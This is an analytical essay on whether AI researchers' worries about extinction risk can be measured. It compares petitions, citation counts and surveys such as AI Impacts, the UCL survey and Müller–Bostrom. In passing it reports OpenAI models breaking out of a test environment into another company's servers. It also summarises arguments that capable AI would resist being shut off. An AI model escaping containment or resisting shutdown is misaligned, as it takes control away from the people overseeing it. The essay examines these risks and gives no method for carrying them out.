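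Employment at an AI company is a different kind of evidence from citations, because staff may have seen unreleased systems and internal test results that no professor has. The statement appeared shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's servers, and employees were well placed to judge how serious that was. They also have interests that professors may lack. Rules that bind its rivals help a company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone, while an employee with shares may lose from any slowdown. These interests conflict, so it's hard to say whether company staff are likely to exaggerate the danger or play it down.

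The total of 1,200 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the statement and chose not to sign, or how many do research. Warnings by individuals are similarly hard to interpret. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that researchers at Anthropic were publicly warning of the danger, among them Jacob Coxon, who wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger". Colleagues who stayed silent may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or disliked posting online.

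### The claim that more cited experts worry less

Critics of extinction warnings can also cite eminent scientists. Besides LeCun, Etzioni, Littman and Ng, these include Alan Bundy, a veteran of automated reasoning, who argues that machines are dangerous when they are too dumb rather than too smart. Scott Fahlman, another long-standing AI researcher, argues that AI systems would not inherently have the instincts for self-preservation and dominance that humans evolved. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* polled five experts, and three answered no.

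The writer Alfred MacDonald went further and looked up the critics' records. MacDonald, in *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?*, used answers from Metafact, a website that puts questions to experts. Eleven had answered the question in his title, and he dropped one whose expertise was only adjacent to AI. Here are the other ten in order of citations:

| Expert | Existential threat? | Citations | h-index |
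|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Extremely unlikely | 15,361 | 67 |
| Fahlman | Extremely unlikely | 12,341 | 29 |
| Bundy | Unlikely | 10,049 | 45 |
| Yampolskiy | Near certain | 6,279 | 44 |
| Chella | Unlikely | 3,840 | 32 |
| O'Brien | Unlikely | 2,598 | 23 |
| Nye | Likely | 1,336 | 17 |
| Pal | Unlikely | 755 | 10 |
| Montañez | Unlikely | 402 | 11 |
| Hadoux | Unlikely | 246 | 9 |

One of MacDonald's two conclusions was that experts agree AI is not an existential threat, since eight of the ten thought it unlikely. But even if Metafact had drawn the ten at random, an eight-to-two split would be compatible with anything from about 44% to 97% of experts being unworried. The ten were instead people who chose to answer a question on a website.

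MacDonald stated his other conclusion most clearly when he shared the article on a forum. In that post, *apologies if this is inappropriate here but I wrote an article*, he claimed that experts with more citations worried less, with the exception of Roman Yampolskiy. That is a large exception, because the table includes only two worried experts. The other, Nye, has more citations and a higher h-index than three of the unworried experts. The two worried experts rank fourth and seventh of the ten by citations, so their average rank is in the middle. Their median number of citations is 3,808, compared with 3,219 for the eight unworried experts, and their median h-index is 30.5, compared with 26.

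The finer gradations in the answers give MacDonald's claim some support. The two most cited experts, Wang and Fahlman, were the only two to choose "extremely unlikely". Across all ten experts, the rank correlation between citations and degree of worry is −0.42, where −1 would mean that worry always fell as citations rose. Removing Yampolskiy strengthens it to −0.63. With so few people, either correlation could be due to chance, and a result that depends this much on one person is little evidence about experts in general.

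MacDonald also added two people who had not answered the question. He placed LeCun, with 293,633 citations, among the unworried, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk with 1,021, among the worried. These two additions reverse the order of the medians, which become 3,840 citations for the unworried and 1,336 for the worried. Adding Hinton and Bengio to the worried group would reverse the order again and give that group a median h-index of 44, compared with 29 for the unworried.

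His third point, that Yudkowsky's h-index of 13 resembles that of a middling professor, is about one person, so it depends on the choice of database but not on the sample. One commenter on the forum found only two of Yudkowsky's papers in Web of Science, a commercial index. Another commenter's own h-index was 8 in one database and 20 in Google Scholar. A third objected that MacDonald's benchmarks for professors came from medicine. MacDonald also attributed to LeCun an essay comparing AI with the video game *Elden Ring*, but BGR's *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'* shows that Julian Togelius wrote it.

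Each side can claim to have the most cited scientist. The Center for AI Safety said Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists, while MacDonald said LeCun was the most cited on Google Scholar under "AI". Google Scholar lists people under subject labels they choose themselves, so both claims could have been true.

### Why a list can't give a rate

All these lists leave out the people who aren't on them. Imagine a field with 1,000 eminent scientists, 60 of whom sign a warning about extinction. Very different divisions of opinion could produce those 60 signatures:

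| Concerned scientists | Unconcerned scientists | Share of the concerned who sign | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 60% | 60 |
| 300 | 700 | 20% | 60 |
| 600 | 400 | 10% | 60 |

A critic could also find 60 unconcerned scientists in every row and publish a list of the same length. The two lists would look evenly matched whether 10% or 60% of the field was concerned. The warning shows only that at least 6% of eminent scientists are concerned, and even that assumes nobody signed it for other reasons, as many signers of the pause letter did.

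A list also doesn't show that eminent scientists are more concerned than others. Suppose the field has 1,000 eminent scientists and 9,000 others, and 20% of each group is concerned. The organisers write to all the eminent scientists but only 900 of the others, and half of the concerned people they reach sign. The list then has 100 eminent signatories and 90 others. More than half of the signatories are eminent, compared with a tenth of the field, even though eminent scientists are no more likely than others to be concerned.

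Selective quotation can also make warnings about AI risk look weaker. If critics quote only senior professors who doubt the risk and contrast them with a few young activists who warn of it, experience will seem to make people sceptical. To test this, a researcher would have to choose people without looking at their records and then compare the records of the two sides.

### A comparison from climate science

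The best-known attempt at such a comparison is *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), in which William Anderegg and colleagues classified 1,372 climate researchers as convinced or unconvinced of human-caused warming. The convinced had contributed to the scientific report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' expert body, or had signed statements supporting its findings. The unconvinced had signed statements of dissent.

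The team then counted each person's climate papers and the citations to their most cited work. They limited the main comparison to people with at least 20 climate papers, to exclude those with little experience of the subject. They found that 97–98% of the most actively publishing researchers were convinced, and that the unconvinced had substantially fewer publications and citations.

Anderegg and colleagues' approach is much better than a list of famous names because it covers both sides and applies the same measures to everyone. But like any figure based on signatures, their 97–98% depends on which statements they used and who had bothered to sign them. The comparison of publication records is also affected by how the groups were selected. The IPCC chooses contributors for their expertise, so a group that includes them will have strong records whatever its members believe.

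Sceptics of human-caused warming also argued that journals were less willing to publish them, in which case a short publication record could reflect their views rather than weaker ability. Citation counts may also favour the majority view, because researchers tend to cite work they agree with. Some critics complained that sorting named scientists into two camps amounted to a blacklist. Others pointed out that credentials don't settle whether a claim is true.

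No one appears to have repeated the study for AI, and MacDonald's table of ten is too small to replace it. Signatures for one side are easy to obtain, but several of the objections to the study would apply more strongly to an AI version. The Center for AI Safety promoted its statement by emphasising how eminent the signatories were, so comparing them with a convenience sample of critics would favour the concerned side. Treating the pause letter as a statement of belief in existential risk would misclassify Vardi and many other signatories.

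Choosing which papers to count would also be harder for AI risk than for climate change, where climate papers are a reasonable measure of experience with the climate. A count of safety papers would favour people who chose the topic because they were worried, and a count of all machine-learning papers would favour senior engineers who may never have studied the risk. Some researchers, like Hinton, also did most of their cited work before they became worried, so their records can't show that the worry grew out of that work.

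A fairer comparison would start with a random sample of authors from the main AI conferences and match concerned authors with similar unconcerned ones. Most of these people have never signed a public statement, so the researchers would have to ask them for their views.

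## Surveys of AI researchers at large

Several teams have surveyed large numbers of AI researchers by email. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, regardless of their eminence or views on risk, which removes the main fault of the open letters. But most recipients don't reply, and those who do may think differently from those who don't.

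### The AI Impacts series

The first two rounds went to authors at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, bringing invitations to around 20,000. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds in detail. The 2024 results appeared only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the main figures.

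| Survey | When researchers answered | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | Not asked |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

In 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580.

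The last column shows answers to a question about the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, instead get a version about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Since 2023, others have received a version limited to the next hundred years. All respondents also get an older question, which assumes that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

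In 2023 the median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general and 10% for a version of the question about loss of control. These group figures are incoherent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves.

Respondents' answers changed much less than the rise in the median from 5% to 10% suggests. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them give at least 10%, then jumps to 10%. Across the three versions of the question, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The mean on the general version rose from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% in 2024.

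The median can also stay the same while other measures change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5%, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, so shorter timelines didn't go with greater pessimism.

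Another team got a lower figure from a similar population. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of researchers from NeurIPS and ICML. Grace and colleagues give its median probability of extremely bad outcomes as 2% and its participation as 524 of 2,652, or about 20%. The team also recontacted people who had answered in 2016, and the year by which they gave human-level AI a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. The difference between 2% and 5% could come from timing, the mix of respondents or chance, but it is a reason not to treat 5% as a stable estimate of the field's views.

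### Answers by seniority, field and prior thought

Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability researchers assigned to extremely bad outcomes. Their main text has no breakdown by citations, the measure MacDonald used when he claimed that more cited experts worry less. Seniority is a partial substitute, because citation counts rise with career length. If highly cited researchers worried much less, senior researchers as a group should have given noticeably lower figures. Highly cited researchers could still differ from little-cited ones of the same age.

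Differences between fields were also small. In 2023, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample, which included four newly added venues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports medians of at least 5% among respondents from both industry and universities, and among those with first degrees from the United States, Europe and Asia. Those who had studied in Asia gave higher figures for extinction or disempowerment. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad.

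Estimates varied more with how much respondents had thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with five options from "very little" to "a great deal". People who had thought about it a lot or a great deal gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest. Studying the subject may raise people's estimates, or people who already find the risk high may read more about it.

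Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer AI Impacts described as showing a particular interest. All the respondents had published at a top AI venue, but most had not studied the future of AI. Someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines and then writes "5%" is giving an impression, not an expert estimate, even if they have a strong publication record in computer vision. Grace claims little more for these numbers. She argues that people often assumed nobody in AI worried about existential risk, and that even rough guesses are enough to disprove this.

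Portfolio also reports that AI Impacts thinks the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because they publish less and less at the venues it uses. Other sources on company staff are much less systematic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes twelve interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with current and former staff. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. About half of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least 10% for the slightly broader outcome it asked about.

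### Who declines to answer

The surveys had response rates between 10% and 17%, so they would overstate concern if worried researchers replied more often than others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an event at Harvard University whose organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the general extinction question. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the 2023 researchers. The audience members weren't AI researchers, and they chose from ranges instead of writing a number, but the gap gives an idea of how much a self-selected group's answers can differ.

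AI Impacts tries to prevent this self-selection. Its 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It also offered $50 for taking part and sent many reminders. People who disliked the questions could still have left once they saw them, but AI Impacts reports that about 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace also calculates that the median would still be 5% in a worst case where the 5% who dropped out and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least concerned people.

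That calculation covers people who started the survey, not the 85% who never did. To see how much they could matter, suppose that a share *p* of all invited researchers would put the risk at 5% or more, and that these people are *r* times as likely to reply as the others. Their share among the respondents is then

q = rp / (1 − p + rp).

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If exactly half of all invited researchers held this view, they must have been about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the others (0.58 / 0.42). If they were more than 1.4 times as likely to reply, the median among all invited researchers would be below 5%.

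A difference in response rates of that size is plausible. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, which implies that men were roughly 1.6 times as likely to reply as women. Nobody has shown a similar difference between worried and unworried researchers, but the 5% median would be sensitive to one.

The finding that many researchers see a substantial risk is less vulnerable to response bias. In 2023, about 47% of respondents to the extinction questions gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with that view had been three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would still be about 23%. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 31% of them and only 10% of the others would have had to take part. A gap that large is hard to explain when the invitation didn't mention risk.

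Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines "a little" or "very little", whose median was also 5%. People who have barely considered a topic are unlikely to fill in a survey because of it, so enthusiasts probably don't account for the result. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, since a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But safety researchers would almost all belong to the 10.3% with a particular interest in the subject.

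Some researchers also decline because they object to such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve did so, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from the research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Twelve responses are far too few to estimate how common such objections are.

The measured differences in response rates between groups don't all inflate the survey's estimate of concern. People who took their first degrees in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their underrepresentation lowers the average. If junior researchers replied more often than senior ones, this would have had little effect on the results, because answers varied little with seniority.

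### How the wording affects the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round, and cited critics who think speculative scenarios distract people from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The worry about framing is reasonable, because people who have never considered extinction may find it more plausible after being asked how probable it is.

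Grace replies that the surveys cover much more than extinction, and that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks before any mention of extinction. In that part of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. In 2024 these figures were 83% and 77%, while the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals received 46% and 43%, according to Portfolio. The order should have been different if the survey had pushed respondents towards fear of extinction.

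The wording of the questions affects the answers. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% on the general extinction question and 9% for extremely bad outcomes. A plausible reason is that respondents to the second question had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Wording affects estimates of dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap.

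Another criticism is that people who aren't used to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. In an earlier experiment that supports this, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace answers that this result is surprising and, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated it. She also says that a researcher with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. This argument is persuasive about people who already had a number in mind, but less so about those who made one up on the spot.

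She concedes that the question's breadth is a weakness. It combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction. A headline reporting a 10% chance of extinction therefore overstates what the researchers said. The combined question is a better match for existential risk, but the answers don't show which of the two outcomes respondents had in mind.

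Some critics suspect that AI Impacts wants results that please its funders, which include Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. Outsiders can check the work because the anonymised 2023 data and the full list of questions are public.

### The University College London survey

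O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) thought asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they object that the AI Impacts surveys treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and that a forecast shows little about how varied or uncertain researchers' views are. Their survey asked researchers to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, along with questions on many other subjects.

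The survey team gathered 43,325 AI papers from a preprint server, dated between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random. This population is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed, because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Of the 4,260 people in the final dataset, who answered between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 71% had a PhD and 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

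O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6% for the UCL survey, which counts the 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it, and the dataset includes 4,260, or 4.3%. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts contrasts 4% for the UCL survey with 15% for its own 2023 survey. That comparison is unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only people in the dataset. For starting the survey, the rates are 15% for AI Impacts and 7.6% for UCL, and for finishing it, 14% and 5.3%. The AI Impacts rates are still about two to three times as high, and AI Impacts offered payment, which UCL did not. The UCL survey's larger sample doesn't make up for its lower response rate, since more replies don't correct a bias in who replies.

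There were 3,718 answers to the question about worries. The researchers read them and attached up to three labels to each. Here are the four most common labels, followed by five that are close to existential risk:

| Label | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
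| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk. But an answer about permanently losing control over AI might have been labelled "alignment and control" or "disempowerment" instead, and both would fall under the AI Impacts question. Their example of a "safety" answer is "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities). The last five labels add up to 12.0%, but one answer could have several of them, so the share with at least one is between 4.0% and 12.0%. At least 88% of researchers therefore named something else.

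The team tested whether researchers' worries differed by gender, sector, optimism, opinion of the public and belief that AGI is inevitable. None of these factors measures a researcher's scientific record. Belief that AGI is inevitable mattered most for existential risk. About 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who didn't consider it inevitable were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Company researchers agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

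### How a median of 5% fits with a share of 3%

The two surveys may seem to contradict each other. If half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, it's surprising that so few name it as their greatest worry. But both results can be true of the same people. Here are 100 invented researchers:

| Estimate of existential risk | Researchers | Name it as their main worry |
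|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0 |
| 5% | 25 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 1 |
| 30% | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 3 |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%, and 35 of the 100 researchers say 10% or more. Yet only three name existential risk as their main worry. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% but worry more about AI-made misinformation because they think it is already doing damage. Others may find it hard to worry about an event they can't picture or do anything about.

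Some people would call this attitude inconsistent. James Koppel argued that even a 1% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop, and if that is right, most of the 100 should put extinction first. The actual researchers may reject the argument, never have considered it, or not take their own estimates seriously enough to act on them. The surveys don't show which of these explanations is correct.

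The share of researchers who count as concerned depends on the action they are asked about, so neither number gives it. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. But only 34% said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, the same share as chose faster progress. 9% chose "much slower", up from 5% in 2023.

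Researchers can also take the risk seriously while thinking little of other people's reasons for doing so. In 2023, 55% of respondents told AI Impacts that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In the same survey, 54% said that the risk that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for, rather than what they want, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

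### Other surveys and the age of the evidence

O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, published by Bao and others in 2025, that grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 40.9%, saw high levels of both, while 20.6% were mainly positive and 9.5% were sceptical. The response rate was 8%, about the same as the UCL survey's rate when counting everyone who started it.

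The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts for a 2025 report. As Portfolio notes, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults, but both groups wanted more regulation. A smaller survey reached 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. About 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

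None of these figures is a probability of extinction. A 2022 survey of computational linguists came closer to measuring one. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of respondents agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, so this figure may be biased in the same way as the others.

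All this evidence is also getting old. The AI Impacts answers from December 2024 were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. A small poll by the news site Cybernews is more recent. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that it ran from 1 to 9 October 2026 and reached 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, and a further 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

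Even with a perfectly random sample, a poll of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this poll's wording differs from that of AI Impacts. It therefore can't show whether researchers' estimates have risen since 2024. In total, 55% favoured a slowdown or a halt, compared with the 34% who preferred slower progress in December 2024. The difference may reflect a real change after the events of 2026, but it could also come from the different wording and much smaller sample.

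## Surveys that set risk specialists beside other researchers

General surveys of AI researchers weren't designed to compare AI risk researchers with others. Several smaller studies surveyed specialists in AI risk, or people close to the subject, and two of them put the same questions to other researchers. In both, the specialists were more worried. But the groups were small, and the organisers often recruited participants through their own conferences or fellowships.

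### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Researchers disagreed about AI risk before it became a specialism. In 1973 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others "substantial".

Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013 and compared their views in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then to assign probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

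| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

Weighted by group size, the average is about 22% for the first two groups and 7% for the other two. The first two groups had chosen to attend a conference about the nature or future of general AI. That describes the difference better than Müller and Bostrom's labels, "theoretical" and "technical", because they also say that the vast majority of the AGI participants did technical work. Few people in the first two groups were AI risk researchers in the strict sense. Müller had organised the first conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or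 hosted the other two, so these participants knew the people running the survey.

The paper's abstract states that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. That figure depends heavily on who replied, because conference participants supplied 115 of the 170 responses. The most cited authors gave those two outcomes a combined 21% chance.

Different expectations about the speed of progress don't explain the gap. In all four groups, the median year by which respondents gave such machines an even chance of existing was between 2040 and 2050. The philosophy conference and the Greek association also gave similar chances (60% and 55%) that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of such machines arriving, yet one group's estimate of catastrophe was three times the other's.

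The most cited authors are the most useful group for judging whether researchers with strong records worry less. Müller and Bostrom took them from a Microsoft citation ranking, without regard to their opinions. The group's mean estimate of 8% is far below the conference participants' estimates but slightly above that of the Greek researchers, who only had to have published in AI to be included. So the poll doesn't suggest that the most cited technical researchers worried less than ordinary ones, though with 29 and 26 respondents in the two groups, it couldn't have detected a modest difference. A few extreme answers can also dominate a mean. If two of the 29 had answered 100% and everyone else 0%, the mean would have been 7%.

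The poll may also have missed the firmest sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had spoken at the first conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer, and three did. They compared these three with the other respondents on when advanced machines would arrive, which does not show whether non-respondents were less worried.

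### Field's survey of 111 people

In a more recent comparison, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people about their knowledge as well as their opinions. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) They had graduate-level training or at least a year's work in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. He found most of the safety researchers through ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded his study.

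Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here are the averages for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
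| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.70 points in the first row. The gap in the last row is less than half as large, because most people in every group thought technical researchers should be concerned. Academics and industry researchers therefore didn't dismiss catastrophic risk, and they were close to neutral on whether other people exaggerate it.

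The safety group is even smaller than it looks. Field puts it at 9.3% of respondents, which would be ten people out of 111. But his career percentages fit a total of 86 people, including eight safety researchers, and all nine of the safety group's averages fit a group of seven. The gap on overstated risks is still probably not due to chance. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, their average would have been 2.14, more than a point below the academics'. The greater problem is that most of them came from a single fellowship, so they may have resembled one another more than they resembled safety researchers in general.

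To measure knowledge, Field asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. Safety researchers knew the safety concepts better and the machine-learning ones slightly less well. This table shows the share of all respondents who had never heard of a concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Meaning | Share unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
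| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that are more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Procedures by which a system learns from data | 0% |
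| Logistic regression | A standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way of representing the probabilities of many linked variables | 41% |

In the survey, 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. The abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it, but the table implies that at least 37% knew a little about it.

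The result for machine learning gives limited support to critics such as Jordan, who say that people who fear AI don't know the engineering. The difference was slight, and safety researchers were weakest on difficult concepts such as Markov random fields, which 44% of the academics didn't know either. Respondents also rated their own familiarity instead of taking a test, so someone who admitted to knowing "a little" may know more than someone who claimed to know a concept well.

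### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees weren't risk specialists, but the interviews are useful here because Gates put the same arguments to all of them and later recorded their h-indices. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences and the other five from recommendations. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, but few people accepted it, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

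Gates presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation, as did 55 of the 91 who responded to the second. This method favours agreement, since anyone who called an argument both valid and invalid counted as accepting it. Accepting an argument also does not necessarily mean being concerned. Seventeen interviewees considered misuse of AI a bigger problem, and eleven considered AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

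In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that researchers who accepted the arguments had a higher h-index on average than those who rejected them. People at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept them, with a rank correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Both results run against the idea that stronger researchers are more sceptical. Academics and company researchers differed little.

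Age could largely explain the link with the h-index. Most interviewees were early in their careers. Their average age was about 31, and the group included 38 doctoral students and three full professors. The median h-index was 8, excluding one extreme value. Gates noticed that the people who rejected the arguments were perhaps a couple of years younger. In Hirsch's model, a steady researcher can gain four h-index points in two years, which is half of this group's median.

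University rank is less open to this objection, but Gates examined dozens of graphs and correlations without correcting for the number of comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. The people who categorized the answers also knew who had given them. The interviews therefore can't establish that better researchers are more receptive to arguments about AI risk. They do count against the claim that better researchers are less receptive, especially alongside the AI Impacts finding that seniority made little difference.

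### What specialists estimate

Two surveys in the early 2020s were limited to people who worked on AI risk. In May 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people. The recipients worked on long-term AI risks at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, or had recently left OpenAI.

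The 44 people who replied estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems failed to do what the people deploying them intended. Their median answers were 20% and 30%. These are far higher than the 5% that AI Impacts found among AI researchers at large in 2022, but the questions were different. A future can be pleasant and still fall drastically short of what was possible, and one respondent gave a higher answer than they would have for destruction alone.

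The specialists' answers differed widely, with one respondent giving about 2% for both questions and another giving 98% and 96%. On the second question, respondents from MIRI averaged 80%, while those who named another employer averaged 28%. The MIRI employee had expected at least 80% of the researchers at five leading organisations to give more than a 10% chance on the first question, but only 11 of 19 did.

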